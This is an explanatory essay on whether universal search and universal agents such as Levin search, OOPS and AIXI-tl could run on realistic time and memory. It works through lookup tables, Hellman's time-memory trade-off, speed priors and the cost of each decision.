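# Time and memory in general intelligence: can brute-force universal search run on real resources, and what does that mean for AGI design?

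## Time, memory and the two extremes

A universal agent can learn to act well in any environment that a computer could simulate. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter gave the best-known designs. His ideal agent, AIXI, is incomputable, meaning that no machine can carry out the calculation that defines it. His AIXI-tl could run on an ordinary computer, and its definition takes only a few lines. It looks for the best policy of limited length l and limited time t, where a policy is a program that maps what the agent has seen so far to its next action. But it would be far too slow to be practical, because the time per decision doubles with every bit added to l. Universal search, which solves a problem by running all programs and giving the shorter ones more time, has the same exponential factor in its running time.

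General intelligence may not need this much time and memory. People and trained neural networks handle a wide range of problems in seconds without running through all programs. Both have a large store of knowledge acquired earlier, and both contain parts suited to particular kinds of problem. How far can this knowledge and these specialised parts replace search, and how much time and memory does it take to acquire them? For the design of an artificial general intelligence (AGI), it also matters whether engineers must build in the specialised parts or the system can learn them.

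At one extreme, an agent could store nothing and compute each answer from scratch; at the other, it could store every answer and compute nothing.

### What "space" can mean

Time here means the number of elementary computing steps a procedure takes. Space can mean three things. Program length is the number of bits needed to write a program down. Working memory is the storage the program uses while it runs. Stored knowledge is information kept from design, evolution or training and reused on later problems.

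The decimals of pi show the difference between program length, working memory and stored knowledge. A program that computes them takes a few hundred characters, but its working memory grows with the number of decimals, and a million decimals fill about 3.3 million bits. A file of the first billion decimals is stored knowledge, since a reader can look up any of them without computing it. If a programmer pastes that file into the program, the program becomes about 3.3 billion bits long. In AIXI-tl, the length limit l covers everything in a policy, including such tables. A policy that carries one megabyte of facts is therefore at least eight million bits long, and each bit doubles the search.

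The simplest form of stored knowledge is a lookup table. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) gives the example of the multiplication table that children memorize, which speeds up longer sums. It also describes an imaginary pupil who knows all two-digit and three-digit products and so doesn't need to calculate them. The table has 100 entries for single-digit numbers, 10,000 for two-digit numbers and a million for three-digit numbers, growing a hundredfold with each added digit.

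A specialised component is a part of a system suited to one kind of problem. It can be designed, like the multiplication circuit in a processor, or learned, like the pupil's table. Specialisation can save time without using much memory, provided the user gives up some generality. The essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* gives sorting as an example. A method that can sort anything by comparing items in pairs needs steps proportional to n log n for n items, whereas a method that works only on numbers or strings can come close to n. For a billion items, log n (to base 2) is about 30.

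### Program length as a measure of simplicity

A universal machine is a computer that can run any program. A pocket calculator is not universal, but a laptop is, apart from its finite memory. Given a program that describes the calculator, or any other computer, the laptop will do whatever that machine does. A program written for one universal machine can therefore run on another with an interpreter of fixed length in front of it, so program length depends little on the choice of machine.

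This lets us measure an object's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it, which is called its Kolmogorov complexity. A string of a million zeros has very low complexity, since "print 0 a million times" produces it. The first million binary digits of pi also have very low complexity, although they look patternless. The record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits. This is because there are fewer than 2^(n−10) programs shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one in a thousand n-bit strings can have a description that saves more than ten bits.

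No program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. If one could, a short program could use it to find and print the first string with a complexity above a billion bits. That short program would then describe the string in fewer than a billion bits, which contradicts the string's complexity.

The universal prior, which Ray Solomonoff introduced around 1960, weights hypotheses by program length, halving the weight for each additional bit. Suppose an observer has seen 0101010101. The hypothesis "01 forever" might take 20 bits to write as a program, and "01 five times, then zeros" might take 35. Both fit the data, but the shorter one gets 2^15, or 32,768, times the weight. AIXI plans with this prior over all computable environments. The prior does not account for running time, and a program of a hundred bits can run for longer than the universe has existed.

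### Inverting a function

Time and stored knowledge can substitute for one another, as in this example from cryptography. Let f be a function that maps each n-bit string to an n-bit string in a scrambled way. Computing f(x) from x is quick. The task is to find an x for which f(x) = y, given only y. There are N = 2^n possible inputs, or 1,073,741,824 for n = 30.

A computer with no store answers each question by trying the inputs one after another, which takes up to N evaluations of f. A computer with a full store evaluates f once on every input and files each x under its output, so it can then answer any question with a single lookup.

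Martin Hellman published a compromise in 1980 in *A Cryptanalytic Time-Memory Trade-Off*. For n = 30, the computer starts from a random string and applies f 1,024 times in succession, keeping only the first and last strings of the resulting chain. It builds 1,024 tables of 1,024 chains each, using a small variation of f for each table so that chains in different tables do not merge. To invert y, it continues the chain from y and checks after each step whether it has reached a stored end point. If it has, it recomputes that chain from the start until it reaches the string just before y, which is the answer. Inverting y takes up to 1,024 steps in each of the 1,024 tables, or about a million in all.

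| Method, for n = 30 | Work in advance | Store | Work per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search every time | none | none | up to 2^30 evaluations (1.07 billion) |
| Hellman's chains | about 2^30 evaluations | 2^20 pairs of strings (8 megabytes) | about 2^20 evaluations (1.05 million) |
| Full table | 2^30 evaluations | 2^30 entries (4 gigabytes) | one lookup |

Because chains overlap, searching one set of tables finds the answer only somewhat more than half the time, and better odds require more tables. In general, the number of stored pairs M and the time per question T satisfy T × M² = N², so setting them equal makes both N^(2/3).

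Building either store takes as much work as one full search, so neither saves work on a single question. For a thousand questions, plain search takes up to 1.07 × 10^12 evaluations, while Hellman's method takes about 2.1 × 10^9, including preparation. Doing a computation once and reusing the stored result is called amortisation.

Hellman's compromise lowers the exponent, but time and memory still grow exponentially with n. At n = 60, the chains need 16 terabytes and the preparation takes 10^18 evaluations. The method works for any f because it doesn't rely on any property of f. When f has a pattern, a short program can do far better. For example, if f adds seven, a program can invert it by subtracting seven.

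### A table that holds every conversation

Philosophers have argued for decades about a machine at the all-memory extreme, which answers by looking up stored replies. In the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with an unseen partner and tries to tell whether it is a person or a program. Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, imagined programmers who list every hour-long conversation in which the machine's side sounds sensible. When the judge types a sentence A, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with A and types its second sentence, B. When the judge types C, the machine finds one that begins with A, B and C, and so on until the hour ends. Block held that this machine would pass the test but "has the intelligence of a toaster", because programmers thought of every clever reply. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent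 depends partly on how a system produces it. *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues instead that the machine's lack of intelligence lies in its linguistic behaviour, not its inner process.

Block knew that the list of conversations would be long. He estimated that there are 10^15 meaningful twenty-word sentences and that an hour of conversation contains perhaps a hundred of them, which gives 10^1500 possible conversations. He replied that the machine only had to be logically possible, because he was arguing against a claim about the concept of intelligence. That is a fair reply for his purpose, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to build an intelligent system.

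McDermott's later count, in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (2013), allows the judge messages of up to 500 characters made mostly of common words. That gives about 3.3 × 10^367 possible messages per turn, and some 10^18,350 positions over fifty turns (McDermott prints 10^17,500, which seems to be a slip). But the machine needs very little working memory, because it only has to keep track of its place in the table. McDermott puts that at about 50,000 bits, or six kilobytes.

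Levesque (2009), in *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, moved the argument to arithmetic, where the entries are easier to count. He was arguing against John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a man who understands no Chinese produces Chinese answers by following a rule book. In Levesque's room, the man adds twenty ten-digit numbers. A book that lists every such sum needs 10^200 entries. A book that explains column addition needs the 100 sums of single digits and a rule for carrying, and the man gets his answer in a few hundred lookups. A table of all sums of two ten-digit numbers falls between these extremes. It has 10^20 entries and still needs the carrying rule, so using it amounts to ordinary addition in base ten billion, and the extra storage makes the work only about ten times shorter.

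Levesque concluded that someone who memorises a book small enough to exist has learned to add. This assumes that every such book describes a real method of addition, which is easier to accept than the corresponding assumption about Chinese. Whether or not that assumption holds, a hundred entries and a short rule can replace 10^200 entries, because the rule captures the structure of addition.

Nobody can write down the rule for conversation, and Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, asked what follows from a lookup table alone. Two people exchange far fewer than 10^20 bits before each judges the other to be conscious, so a table of all their possible exchanges is finite, and a program that passes the Turing test exists in the mathematical sense. Anyone who thinks that no computer could pass must therefore argue about resources. They could conjecture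 that every passing program is exponentially inefficient in the length of the test, which would make the table close to the best possible program. Aaronson saw no compelling evidence for this conjecture and little hope of a proof. He also reported a variant from the mathematician Gil Kalai, in which an efficient program might exist but finding it takes exponential resources. This variant closely fits universal agents, since their best policy may run quickly even if finding it takes an infeasible amount of computation.

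Lookup time grows with the size of the table, because a bigger table takes up more room and no signal can cross it faster than light. *The Information-theoretic and Algorithmic Approach to Human, Animal and Artificial Cognition* (2015) idealises lookup time as constant, however large the table. It correctly infers that the mind is not a lookup table, since people do pass the test and no table of the required size could fit in the universe.

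Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculated how long a conversation Block's machine could sustain within physical limits. He assumed that its table stores one bit per Planck volume, a tiny unit derived from the fundamental physical constants, and that speech carries about 17 bits a second. A table the size of the universe would then cover 37 seconds of conversation. In a universe ten times as old, it would cover 0.6 seconds more. When Shieber also required the signal to reach the entry and return in time for the reply, the limit fell to about 27 seconds. A store one mile in radius, holding a terabit per cubic centimetre, would cover less than six seconds.

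McDermott's own reply to Block concerned where the table could come from. If actors had written all the answers, the machine would only transmit the actors' thoughts, so he ruled that origin out. He instead imagined that cognitive science one day produces a program that models a person. Compilers often speed up a program by "unrolling" a loop, which means writing out its repetitions one after another. Someone could unroll the model for every message that a judge might type within an hour, producing a huge tree of if-statements equivalent to Block's table. Each step of the unrolling preserves the behaviour and requires no thought, and McDermott could find no step at which the intelligence would vanish. He argued that if the model has mental states, so does the table. Block had already allowed that his programmers might choose the answers from a psychological theory, so the two disagree about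 whether the unrolled copy inherits any mental states the model has.

The unrolled table has low Kolmogorov complexity for its size, at most the combined length of the model and a short program that unrolls it. Unrolling adds no knowledge, because it only runs the model in advance on every possible conversation, even though each judge will hold just one.

### What resources are plausible

The physicist Seth Lloyd estimated in *Computational Capacity of the Universe* (2002) that the observable universe can have performed about 10^120 operations on about 10^90 bits since the Big Bang. An alphabet of 30 symbols (the letters, a space and three punctuation marks) allows about 10^90 possible messages of 61 characters, or about ten English words. A table with one entry for each message would therefore have about as many entries as Lloyd's universe has bits. Aaronson cites a higher cosmological bound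 of 10^122 bits, which raises the message length to about 82 characters. Including only meaningful sentences allows even longer messages, but with Block's figure of 10^15 such sentences, there are already 10^90 possible sequences of six.

Industry works on a much smaller scale. The research institute Epoch AI estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4, released in 2025. Later training runs may well have used more. A procedure therefore has plausible resources if its total operations, including preparation, are at most a few factors of ten above that figure. For storage, a million 30-terabyte disks hold 2.4 × 10^20 bits. Aaronson's standard for an efficient program is that its time, memory and length must be modest enough for a system the size of a human brain, with some 10^11 neurons and 10^14 synapses.

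The all-time extreme is no more feasible on these figures than the giant table. A search that spends a single step on each program of l bits takes 2^l steps. It uses up Grok 4's budget at 88 bits, or eleven characters of program text, and Lloyd's budget for the universe at 398 bits, or just under fifty characters.

*Complexity no Bar to AI* disputes the claim that complexity theory tightly limits machine intelligence. It argues that a powerful agent can always use more resources, and that a thousandfold or millionfold increase in computing can overcome steep growth in difficulty. But a millionfold increase lets exhaustive search reach programs only about twenty bits longer. Accepting approximate answers or giving up generality, which the essay suggests, helps more because it can reduce the exponent itself. The essay also lists the computable versions of AIXI among algorithms with "excellent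 asymptotics but abysmal constant factors". The factor 2^l is a constant in this sense because it depends on the program's length, l, and stays the same as the problem grows.

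## Levin search: running every program on a problem whose answer can be checked

Some problems have answers that are hard to find but easy to check. Nobody can factor a typical 600-digit product of two large primes, but a computer can multiply the two factors in a fraction of a second. *Universal Sequential Search Problems* (Levin, 1973) defines a class of such problems, in which the task is to take a given x and find a y of comparable length that passes a quick test. Inverting the function f in Hellman's example is one of these problems. The two-page paper ends with a theorem, stated without proof, that every problem in the class has an algorithm whose running time is optimal up to a constant factor and a modest added term. In *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem* (2022), Levin recalled that the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov found this kind of optimality too abstract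 but agreed that Levin could include it.

### The phases and the bound

The algorithm, now known as Levin search, runs all programs on the problem and checks what they print. Schaul and Schmidhuber (2010) describe it in phases in *Towards Practical Universal Search*. In phase i, the computer runs every program of at most i bits for 2^(i−l) steps, where l is the program's length. A verifier checks whether any output solves the problem, and its steps count towards the limit. In phase 10, for example, a 3-bit program gets 128 steps, a 7-bit program gets 8 and a 10-bit program gets one. If no output passes, phase i + 1 restarts these programs from the beginning and gives each one twice as many steps.

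Assume that no program is a prefix of another. The fractions 2^(−l) of all programs then add up to at most 1, so phase i takes at most 2^i steps. Suppose a program of length l solves the problem in t steps, including the time to check the answer. It succeeds no later than the first phase i in which 2^(i−l) is at least t, and in that phase 2^i is less than 2 × 2^l × t. All the earlier phases together also take fewer than 2 × 2^l × t steps, so the whole search takes fewer than 4 × 2^l × t steps.

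A 20-bit solver that takes 1,000 steps succeeds in phase 30, which takes about 10^9 steps, or about one second on a computer that performs a billion steps a second. A 40-bit solver with the same running time succeeds in phase 50, which takes about 10^15 steps, or about 13 days. For a 60-bit solver, the last phase would take 37,000 years.

If p takes n² steps on a problem of size n, the search also takes time proportional to n², even if nobody has thought of p. But the factor 2^l multiplies the running time on every problem, including the smallest. The search also never halts if no answer exists, as *On Optimal Inverters* notes, so the user gets no signal to give up.

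The program p only needs to solve the problem at hand. One such program prints the answer y and is only slightly longer than y, so Levin search is never much worse, apart from a constant factor, than trying all possible answers. It does far better when a short, fast program can produce the answer. In effect, it tries candidates in order of l + log₂ t, so a long answer with a simple pattern can come before a short answer with no pattern.

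Trevisan (2010), in *The Program-Enumeration Bottleneck in Average-Case Complexity Theory*, asked whether the exponential dependence on program length could be made polynomial. For any answer y, there is a program that simply prints y and is only slightly longer than y. So if the bound held for every program and every problem with a polynomial in l in place of 2^l, the search would find any quickly checkable answer in polynomial time. That would prove P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false. A universal search therefore probably can't avoid the exponential factor without giving up some generality.

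Under the order l + log t, adding a bit of stored knowledge to a program delays its discovery unless the bit at least halves the running time. The table of 100 single-digit products takes about 700 bits, so it would have to make the program 2^700 times faster. The search would therefore find a short program that computes the products long before it found one that contains them. *Frontier Search*, by Sun, Glasmachers and colleagues, studies other trade-offs between length and time, for problems where there is reason to favour short programs over fast ones or the reverse.

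### Restarting saves memory

Because each phase restarts every program, the computer only has to store one program at a time and what it has written. A program can't write more cells than it takes steps, so the 20-bit solver needs at most about 1,000 cells. A very short program that never stops could fill hundreds of millions of cells during phase 30, but the computer can erase them before the next program starts.

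*The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) describes Levin search without restarts. All programs run side by side, and each program of length l gets a fraction 2^(−l) of the computer's time. A solver p of length l that needs t steps on its own therefore finishes within 2^l × t steps. The computer must keep the state of every unfinished program, which in the 20-bit example means up to a billion states. Restarting avoids this but makes the bound at most four times larger.

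A still simpler scheme numbers the programs and runs program 1 at every second step, program 2 at every second step of those left over, and so on. Program k then takes about 2^k times its own running time, which is a huge slowdown even for a 20-bit program, since its number can be around a million. Hutter pointed out that the scheme is still at most a constant factor slower than Levin search, though that constant is large too, because Levin search is itself a program with a fixed number on the list.

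### Searching for proofs

Levin search helps little when checking an answer takes about as long as finding it. Hutter's example is multiplying two n × n matrices. The schoolbook method takes about 2n³ steps, and he knew of no way to verify a product in fewer than about n^2.81 steps, which is how long a faster multiplication method takes. His algorithm avoids checking outputs by running only programs that it has proved correct. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) describes this as searching the space of proofs instead of the space of programs.

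The algorithm starts from a formal specification of the function to be computed, such as a slow program known to be correct. It divides the computer's time among three processes:

- With 10% of the time, it goes through all proofs in a formal system. Whenever a proof establishes that some program computes the specified function within a time bound t(x), the program and its bound go on a list.
- With another 10%, it computes the listed bounds for the actual input x and notes which program has the lowest.
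- With the remaining 80%, it runs the program that currently has the lowest bound, for 1 step, then 2, 4, 8 and so on. Each run starts afresh with whichever program is then in front.

Suppose that the best program is already in front and has a bound of t steps. It finishes in the first run of at least t steps, which is shorter than 2t. The earlier runs together also take fewer than 2t steps. These 4t steps are 80% of the total, so the total is 5t. Hutter's full bound is

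time ≤ 5 × t(x) + d × (time to compute t(x)) + c.

The constants d and c depend on the program found but not on the input, and they now contain the exponential factor. If the shortest proof has L bits, c is 40 × 2^(L+1) times a term that grows with L². If that term is simply L², c is about 10^36 steps for a proof of 100 bits, or about a dozen characters. A formal proof that a useful program is correct and fast is much longer than that.

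The constant d is 40 times 2 to the combined length of the program and its time bound. It multiplies the time needed to compute the bound, so it matters little when the bound is a simple formula like 2n³, which takes almost no time to compute. But for many programs nobody knows a good formula, and the only way to compute a tight bound may be to run the program and count its steps. Then d multiplies the program's whole running time, so the search is again slowed by a large constant factor.

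Hutter noted that the proof search doesn't depend on x, so a computer can save its progress and spend the time c only once. This is amortisation, as with Hellman's tables, but it doesn't help here because nobody can finish the preparation. A further result is that the fastest program for a function is, up to a constant factor in time, also among the shortest that provably compute it. One can take the shortest program and put Hutter's algorithm in front of it, which adds only a fixed number of bits. The resulting program gets its speed by searching for a faster one, so its running time still includes c. AIXI-tl applies a related proof search to policies.

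### Reusing earlier solutions

The length of a solver depends on what the computer has already stored. If calling a stored routine shortens a 40-bit program to 25 bits, the search becomes 32,768 times faster. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) proves a theorem linking learned information to search time.

Levin doubts that the constant has to be enormous. In his 2022 account, he observes that human brains evolved for jumping in trees, not for writing mathematics, yet people have proved Fermat's Last Theorem. He infers that people must have an efficient and fairly universal guessing method built in. Such a method would need a very concise programming language, because each wasted bit doubles the search time, and he takes people's broad agreement about what is "neat" as a sign that brains have one. He calls this "just a feeling". Accumulated knowledge could also explain such proofs,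 as Levin partly grants when he says that they are the work of many minds who have read a huge number of papers. A mathematician who knows thousands of earlier results may need to add only a little to them, even if the proof would be very long from scratch.

Schmidhuber's *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, published in versions from 2002 to 2004, introduces OOPS, a search that stores earlier solutions. OOPS works through tasks in a given order. When it finds a program that solves a task, it freezes the program in memory, where later programs can call it or edit a copy of it. On the next task, OOPS spends half its time on the latest successful program and extensions of it, and the other half on new programs. If the aim is a general solver, the new programs must also solve all the earlier tasks. A running program can redirect the search by changing the probabilities of the instructions that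 may follow.

OOPS replaces the fraction 2^(−l) with a probability P that can depend on the stored code. If a solver takes k steps, OOPS finds it within about 8k/P steps. The 8 is the product of three factors of two, which come from splitting the time in half, repeating runs with doubled time limits, and undoing each program's changes to memory. Schmidhuber expected the overhead on real computers to stay below a factor of 100.

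He tested OOPS on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves n disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves, more than a billion for 30 disks, but a program of a few lines can generate it by calling itself twice. Starting with 71 instructions and no training, OOPS couldn't solve the puzzle with more than three disks in a week on a personal computer.

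Schmidhuber therefore trained it first on an easier problem, which was to print n ones followed by n twos when given n. This also has a short recursive solution. He set this problem for each n from 1 to 30, then the Hanoi problem for 1 to 30 disks.

| Stage | Steps so far | Time so far |
|---|---|---|
| General program for ones and twos, found at n = 6 | 3.1 × 10^10 | about 0.3 days |
| Program for one and two disks | 2.6 × 10^11 | more than 1 day |
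| General Hanoi program, found at three disks | 5.4 × 10^11 | about 3 days |
| All 60 tasks solved | 6.8 × 10^11 | about 4 days |

Once OOPS had the general program for ones and twos, it solved the remaining 24 tasks of that kind in about 20 milliseconds. It spent most of the last day of the experiment running the finished Hanoi program, which needed 33 billion steps for 30 disks alone. The stack that OOPS used to undo changes never held more than 20,000 elements, so the search needed little working memory.

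The first three instructions of the Hanoi program raise the probabilities of the instructions that the earlier solution contains, including those for defining and calling a procedure. The remaining seven build the recursive Hanoi procedure without calling the earlier solution. Schmidhuber calculated that the whole program had a probability of 9.3 × 10^−11, whereas the last seven instructions alone would have had a probability of 4.5 × 10^−14 if the first three hadn't raised it. In Levin's terms, this shortened the program from about 44 bits to 33. Schmidhuber estimated that it made the search roughly 1,000 times faster, taking a few days instead of several years.

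That factor is calculated from the probabilities, since nobody ran the untrained search for years to compare. Schmidhuber also supplied much of the knowledge himself. He gave OOPS instructions for moving a disk and for swapping the roles of the pegs, raised the probabilities of the instructions needed to reach them, and chose a training problem that happened to require recursion. OOPS can't invent its own sequence of easier tasks, and a badly chosen sequence can take longer to solve than the final task alone. As the store of saved code grows, a program also needs more instructions to pick out the useful piece.

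Even with a helpful store, the exponential factor limits how much a system can add in one step. Schmidhuber estimated that a computer with the mass of the sun, working at the limits of physics, might take one minute to find an additional 200-bit program that runs for 10^20 steps. He expected additional programs of 300 bits to remain out of reach for centuries.

Tailoring the language to the task can shorten the search even more than reusing earlier programs. Schmidhuber calculated that if he had removed every instruction except the seven kinds in the essential part of the Hanoi program, the program's probability would have risen to 1.2 × 10^−6. OOPS could then have solved ten disks within an hour without any training, but its language would no longer have been universal. Schaul and Schmidhuber regard this trade-off between generality and speed as unavoidable.

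They also tested a highly specialised version of Levin search on 100 logic problems, each asking whether some choice of true and false for 250 variables satisfies a formula. Half had no solution. The search's language could express only two existing solvers, one of them with different random starting points. One solver was quick when a solution existed but never halted otherwise, and the other was slower but could handle both cases. The combined search was never more than three times slower than the better of the two. However, experts had already written the solvers, so the search only had to choose between them.

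### The speed prior

In 2002 Schmidhuber proposed the speed prior, a computable alternative to the universal prior that gives slow hypotheses less weight. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016) analysed it and a variant of their own in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*. Up to a constant factor, Schmidhuber's prior, S_Fast, gives a program of length l that produces the data in t steps a weight of 2^(−2l)/t. Their variant, S_Kt, gives it a weight of 2^(−l)/t, so doubling the running time halves the weight, just as adding one bit to the program does. Levin search trades time against length at the same rate.

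In the earlier example of the string 0101010101, the universal prior gave a 20-bit hypothesis 32,768 times the weight of a 35-bit one. Under S_Kt, the shorter hypothesis loses this advantage if it takes more than 32,768 times as long to run. Under S_Fast, where each bit counts twice, it would have to take a billion times as long to lose it.

Filan and colleagues asked how well each prior predicts a sequence of n symbols, one symbol at a time, and how long the predictions take to compute. Their results depend on whether a program can generate the sequence in time polynomial in n.

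| | S_Fast | S_Kt |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on a sequence that a fast program generates without randomness | at most proportional to log n | at most proportional to log n |
| Extra errors on random sequences with quickly computable probabilities | no useful bound known | at most of order √(n log n) |
| Time to compute, for any sequence | exponential | doubly exponential |
| Time to compute, for a sequence that a fast program generates | polynomial | exponential |

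The predictor makes few errors because it reduces the weight of wrong hypotheses each time they fail. For S_Fast, the total number of errors is at most roughly proportional to 2l + log t, where l is the length in bits of the program that generates the sequence and t is the number of steps it takes. A 20-bit program that takes n³ steps would cause something like a hundred errors in a million symbols. With random sequences, a program that reproduces the data must also contain the random part, and S_Fast counts each of those bits twice, so the same proof gives no useful bound.

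Neither prior is computable in polynomial time for all sequences. To prove this, Filan and colleagues supposed that one of them was, and built a sequence whose next symbol is always the one to which that prior gives the lower probability. Predictions based on the prior are therefore wrong every time. But a fast program could generate the sequence, so the predictions should contain few errors, which is a contradiction.

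S_Fast therefore does best on speed, taking polynomial time on the sequences it provably predicts well. But the polynomial includes a factor of 2^(2l), where l is the length in bits of the program that generates the sequence. This is the square of the factor in Levin search, and it is about 10^12 for a 20-bit program and 10^24 for a 40-bit program.

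## AIXI-tl: the best policy of limited length and time

Levin search needs a quick test for every candidate answer. An agent choosing an action usually has no such test, because the consequences may not appear until much later. AIXI instead defines the best action as the one with the highest expected reward. AIXI-tl searches for actions with high expected reward and reaches each decision in a limited, though enormous, number of steps.

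### AIXI in one formula

Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, describes an agent and an environment that take turns. In each cycle the agent performs an action, and the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. Both are programs. The policy p computes the next action from the percepts so far, and the environment program q computes the next percept from the actions so far. The agent lives for m cycles and tries to collect as much reward as possible. In cycle k, AIXI follows the policy

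p* = argmax_p Σ_q 2^(−l(q)) × V(p, q).

- V(p, q) is the total reward from cycle k to cycle m if policy p acts in environment q.
- l(q) is the length of q in bits, so 2^(−l(q)) is the weight of q under the universal prior.
- Σ_q adds up the results for every program q that reproduces all the percepts so far, given the actions that the agent took.
- argmax_p picks the policy with the largest sum, among those that agree with the agent's actions so far.

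AIXI performs the next action of p* and repeats the calculation in the following cycle.

Suppose that only two environment programs fit the history, one of 20 bits and one of 23 bits, and that ten cycles remain. The left button gives a reward of 1 in both programs. The right button gives 0 in the shorter program and 3 in the longer one. The shorter program has 2^3 = 8 times the weight. In units of 2^(−23), always pressing left scores 8 × 10 + 10 = 90. Pressing right once, and continuing only if it gives a reward, scores 8 × 9 + 30 = 102, so AIXI tries the right button. If only one cycle remained, it would press left, because left would score 9 and right would score 3. The formula has no separate rule for exploration because V already includes the value of new information.

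AIXI's definition ignores computing time. Hutter wanted an agent that learns in as few cycles as possible, however many steps each cycle takes. His example is a message encrypted with RSA, which is secure only because factoring large numbers is slow. A short program can factor the public key by trying every divisor and then decrypt the message. Because the program is short, AIXI has very little to learn, even though the program would run for longer than anyone could wait.

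### Why no program can compute AIXI

The sum over q includes every program that reproduces the history. Some programs run for a very long time before they print anything, and no general procedure can determine whether a program that is still running will ever produce the right percepts. A computer therefore has no general way to determine whether its sum is complete.

*On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves by contradiction that no program can compute AIXI's actions. If one could, another program could simulate AIXI and serve as its environment. This environment would give no reward as long as the agent did what AIXI does, and a reward of 1 in every cycle after the agent first did something else. Because the environment is computable, it has some fixed weight w in AIXI's calculation. AIXI receives no reward there and learns to expect none, so its expected reward eventually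 falls below w. But AIXI would also calculate that a different action was worth at least w, so it would have to take that action. This contradicts the assumption that the environment simulates AIXI correctly.

A function is limit computable, a weaker property than computability, if some program prints a series of guesses that converges to the right value, even if nobody can tell when a guess is close enough. Hutter (2000), in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, described AIXI's actions as computable in this sense. Leike and Hutter found that AIXI with an infinite horizon, as Hutter later defined it, is not limit computable for at least some choices of universal machine.

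Ties are part of the difficulty. If two actions have exactly the same value, their estimates may keep switching order for ever, and no finite computation can establish that the true values are equal. The infinite horizon adds another difficulty, because the definition counts rewards only in futures that never end. Leike and Hutter give an example in which one action gives a reward of 1 and the environment then stops, while another gives a tiny reward ε and the environment then continues for ever without further reward. An agent that follows the definition chooses the second action.

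They remove the horizon problem by counting each reward when it arrives, whether or not the environment continues. Ties stop being a problem if the agent accepts any policy whose expected reward is always within ε of the best. With both changes, an ε-optimal version of AIXI is limit computable, even with an infinite horizon. For a finite lifetime, only the second change is needed. They do not settle whether exact AIXI with a finite lifetime is limit computable.

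The ε-optimal version is still not computable in general. For a suitable universal machine and a tolerance of 1/9, any program that computed it could also solve the halting problem, which asks whether a given program ever stops. Limit computability also puts no bound on how long convergence takes, so a computer could improve its guesses for a century and still rank the wrong action first. Hutter called the convergence extremely slow and of no direct practical use.

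### Policies that estimate their own reward

Hutter rejected a natural way to make AIXI computable, which is to leave out environment programs that are too long or too slow, because the agent would still have to plan by going through all possible futures. With ten possible actions, ten possible percepts and ten cycles of planning, there are 10^20 futures for each environment program. The resulting agent would outperform only agents that plan by the same brute force with a single environment program. Hutter noted that a chess player that examines every line of play in a reasonable time is very poor.

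AIXI-tl therefore puts the limits on policies. It runs every policy of at most l bits for at most t steps per cycle and takes the best proposed action. A policy can use any planning method within these limits, including shortcuts that nobody has thought of. AIXI-tl needs a way to compare the proposals, but the ideal measure, the sum in AIXI's formula, is not computable.

In Hutter's solution, each policy outputs an estimate of its reward along with its action. Since a policy could output an arbitrarily high estimate, AIXI-tl only admits policies proven never to overestimate their reward, though they may underestimate it. Hutter calls a policy p a valid approximation, written VA(p), if its estimate never exceeds its true value Σ_q 2^(−l(q)) × V(p, q), whatever the history.

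In the button example, a policy can reach a valid claim by running the 20-bit and 23-bit environment programs, checking that both reproduce the history, and calculating that trying the right button scores 102 units. If rewards are never negative, the programs it has not considered cannot lower this total, so 102 is not an overestimate. A policy with more time can include more programs and raise its claim. Given enough time and length, some provably valid policies have claims arbitrarily close to AIXI's optimum, so Hutter expects AIXI-tl to approach AIXI as its limits grow.

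Proofs can also save a policy from running slow environment programs. Suppose a 50-bit program describes the environment but takes years to run, and a 500-bit program gives the same output in a second. A policy that can prove the two equivalent can run the 500-bit program and still count its rewards with the 50-bit program's weight, which is 2^450 times larger.

### The nine steps

The algorithm limits each policy to l bits and t steps per cycle, and each proof to l_P bits. It works as follows.

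1. Write out every string of l_P bits and read it as a proof in a fixed formal system. Keep each policy p for which one of the strings proves VA(p).
2. Discard every policy longer than l.
3. Put a time limit on the rest. If a policy has not finished after t steps in some cycle, stop it, set its claim to zero and give it an arbitrary action.
4. Start the first cycle.
5. Run every remaining policy on the history so far, letting it continue from where it stopped in the cycle before. Each one prints a claim and an action.
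6. Select the policy with the highest claim.
7. Perform its action.
8. Receive the next percept.
9. Return to step 5 for the next cycle.

A policy takes part in every cycle even if it would have acted differently in the past. Its input includes the actions AIXI-tl actually took, so it can make a new proposal based on the present situation. A policy that was useless for the first thousand cycles may still be selected in the next one.

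Hutter's Theorem 14 gives the guarantee and the costs. Take any policy of at most l bits that needs at most t steps per cycle and has a proof of validity of at most l_P bits. AIXI-tl's claim is at least as high as that policy's claim in every cycle and after every history. The costs are as follows, up to constant factors:

- AIXI-tl's own program has a length of log(l × t × l_P).
- The set-up in steps 1 to 3 takes l_P² × 2^(l_P) steps.
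- Each later cycle takes 2^l × t steps.

The program is short because it contains only a fixed text and the three limits. For l = 100, t = 10^6 and l_P = 200, the limits take about 34 bits.

### What a decision costs

The next table ignores constant factors and assumes a computer that performs 10^18 steps a second, roughly the speed of the fastest supercomputers. Each policy gets a million steps per cycle.

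| Limit l | Steps per decision | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | 10^12 | a microsecond |
| 60 bits | 10^24 | 13 days |
| 100 bits | 10^36 | 40 billion years |
| 400 bits | 10^126 | 10^101 years |

One decision at a limit of 100 bits takes almost three times the age of the universe. At 400 bits, or 50 bytes, the factor 2^l alone exceeds Lloyd's estimate of 10^120 operations for the whole universe, so giving each policy only one step per cycle would not help.

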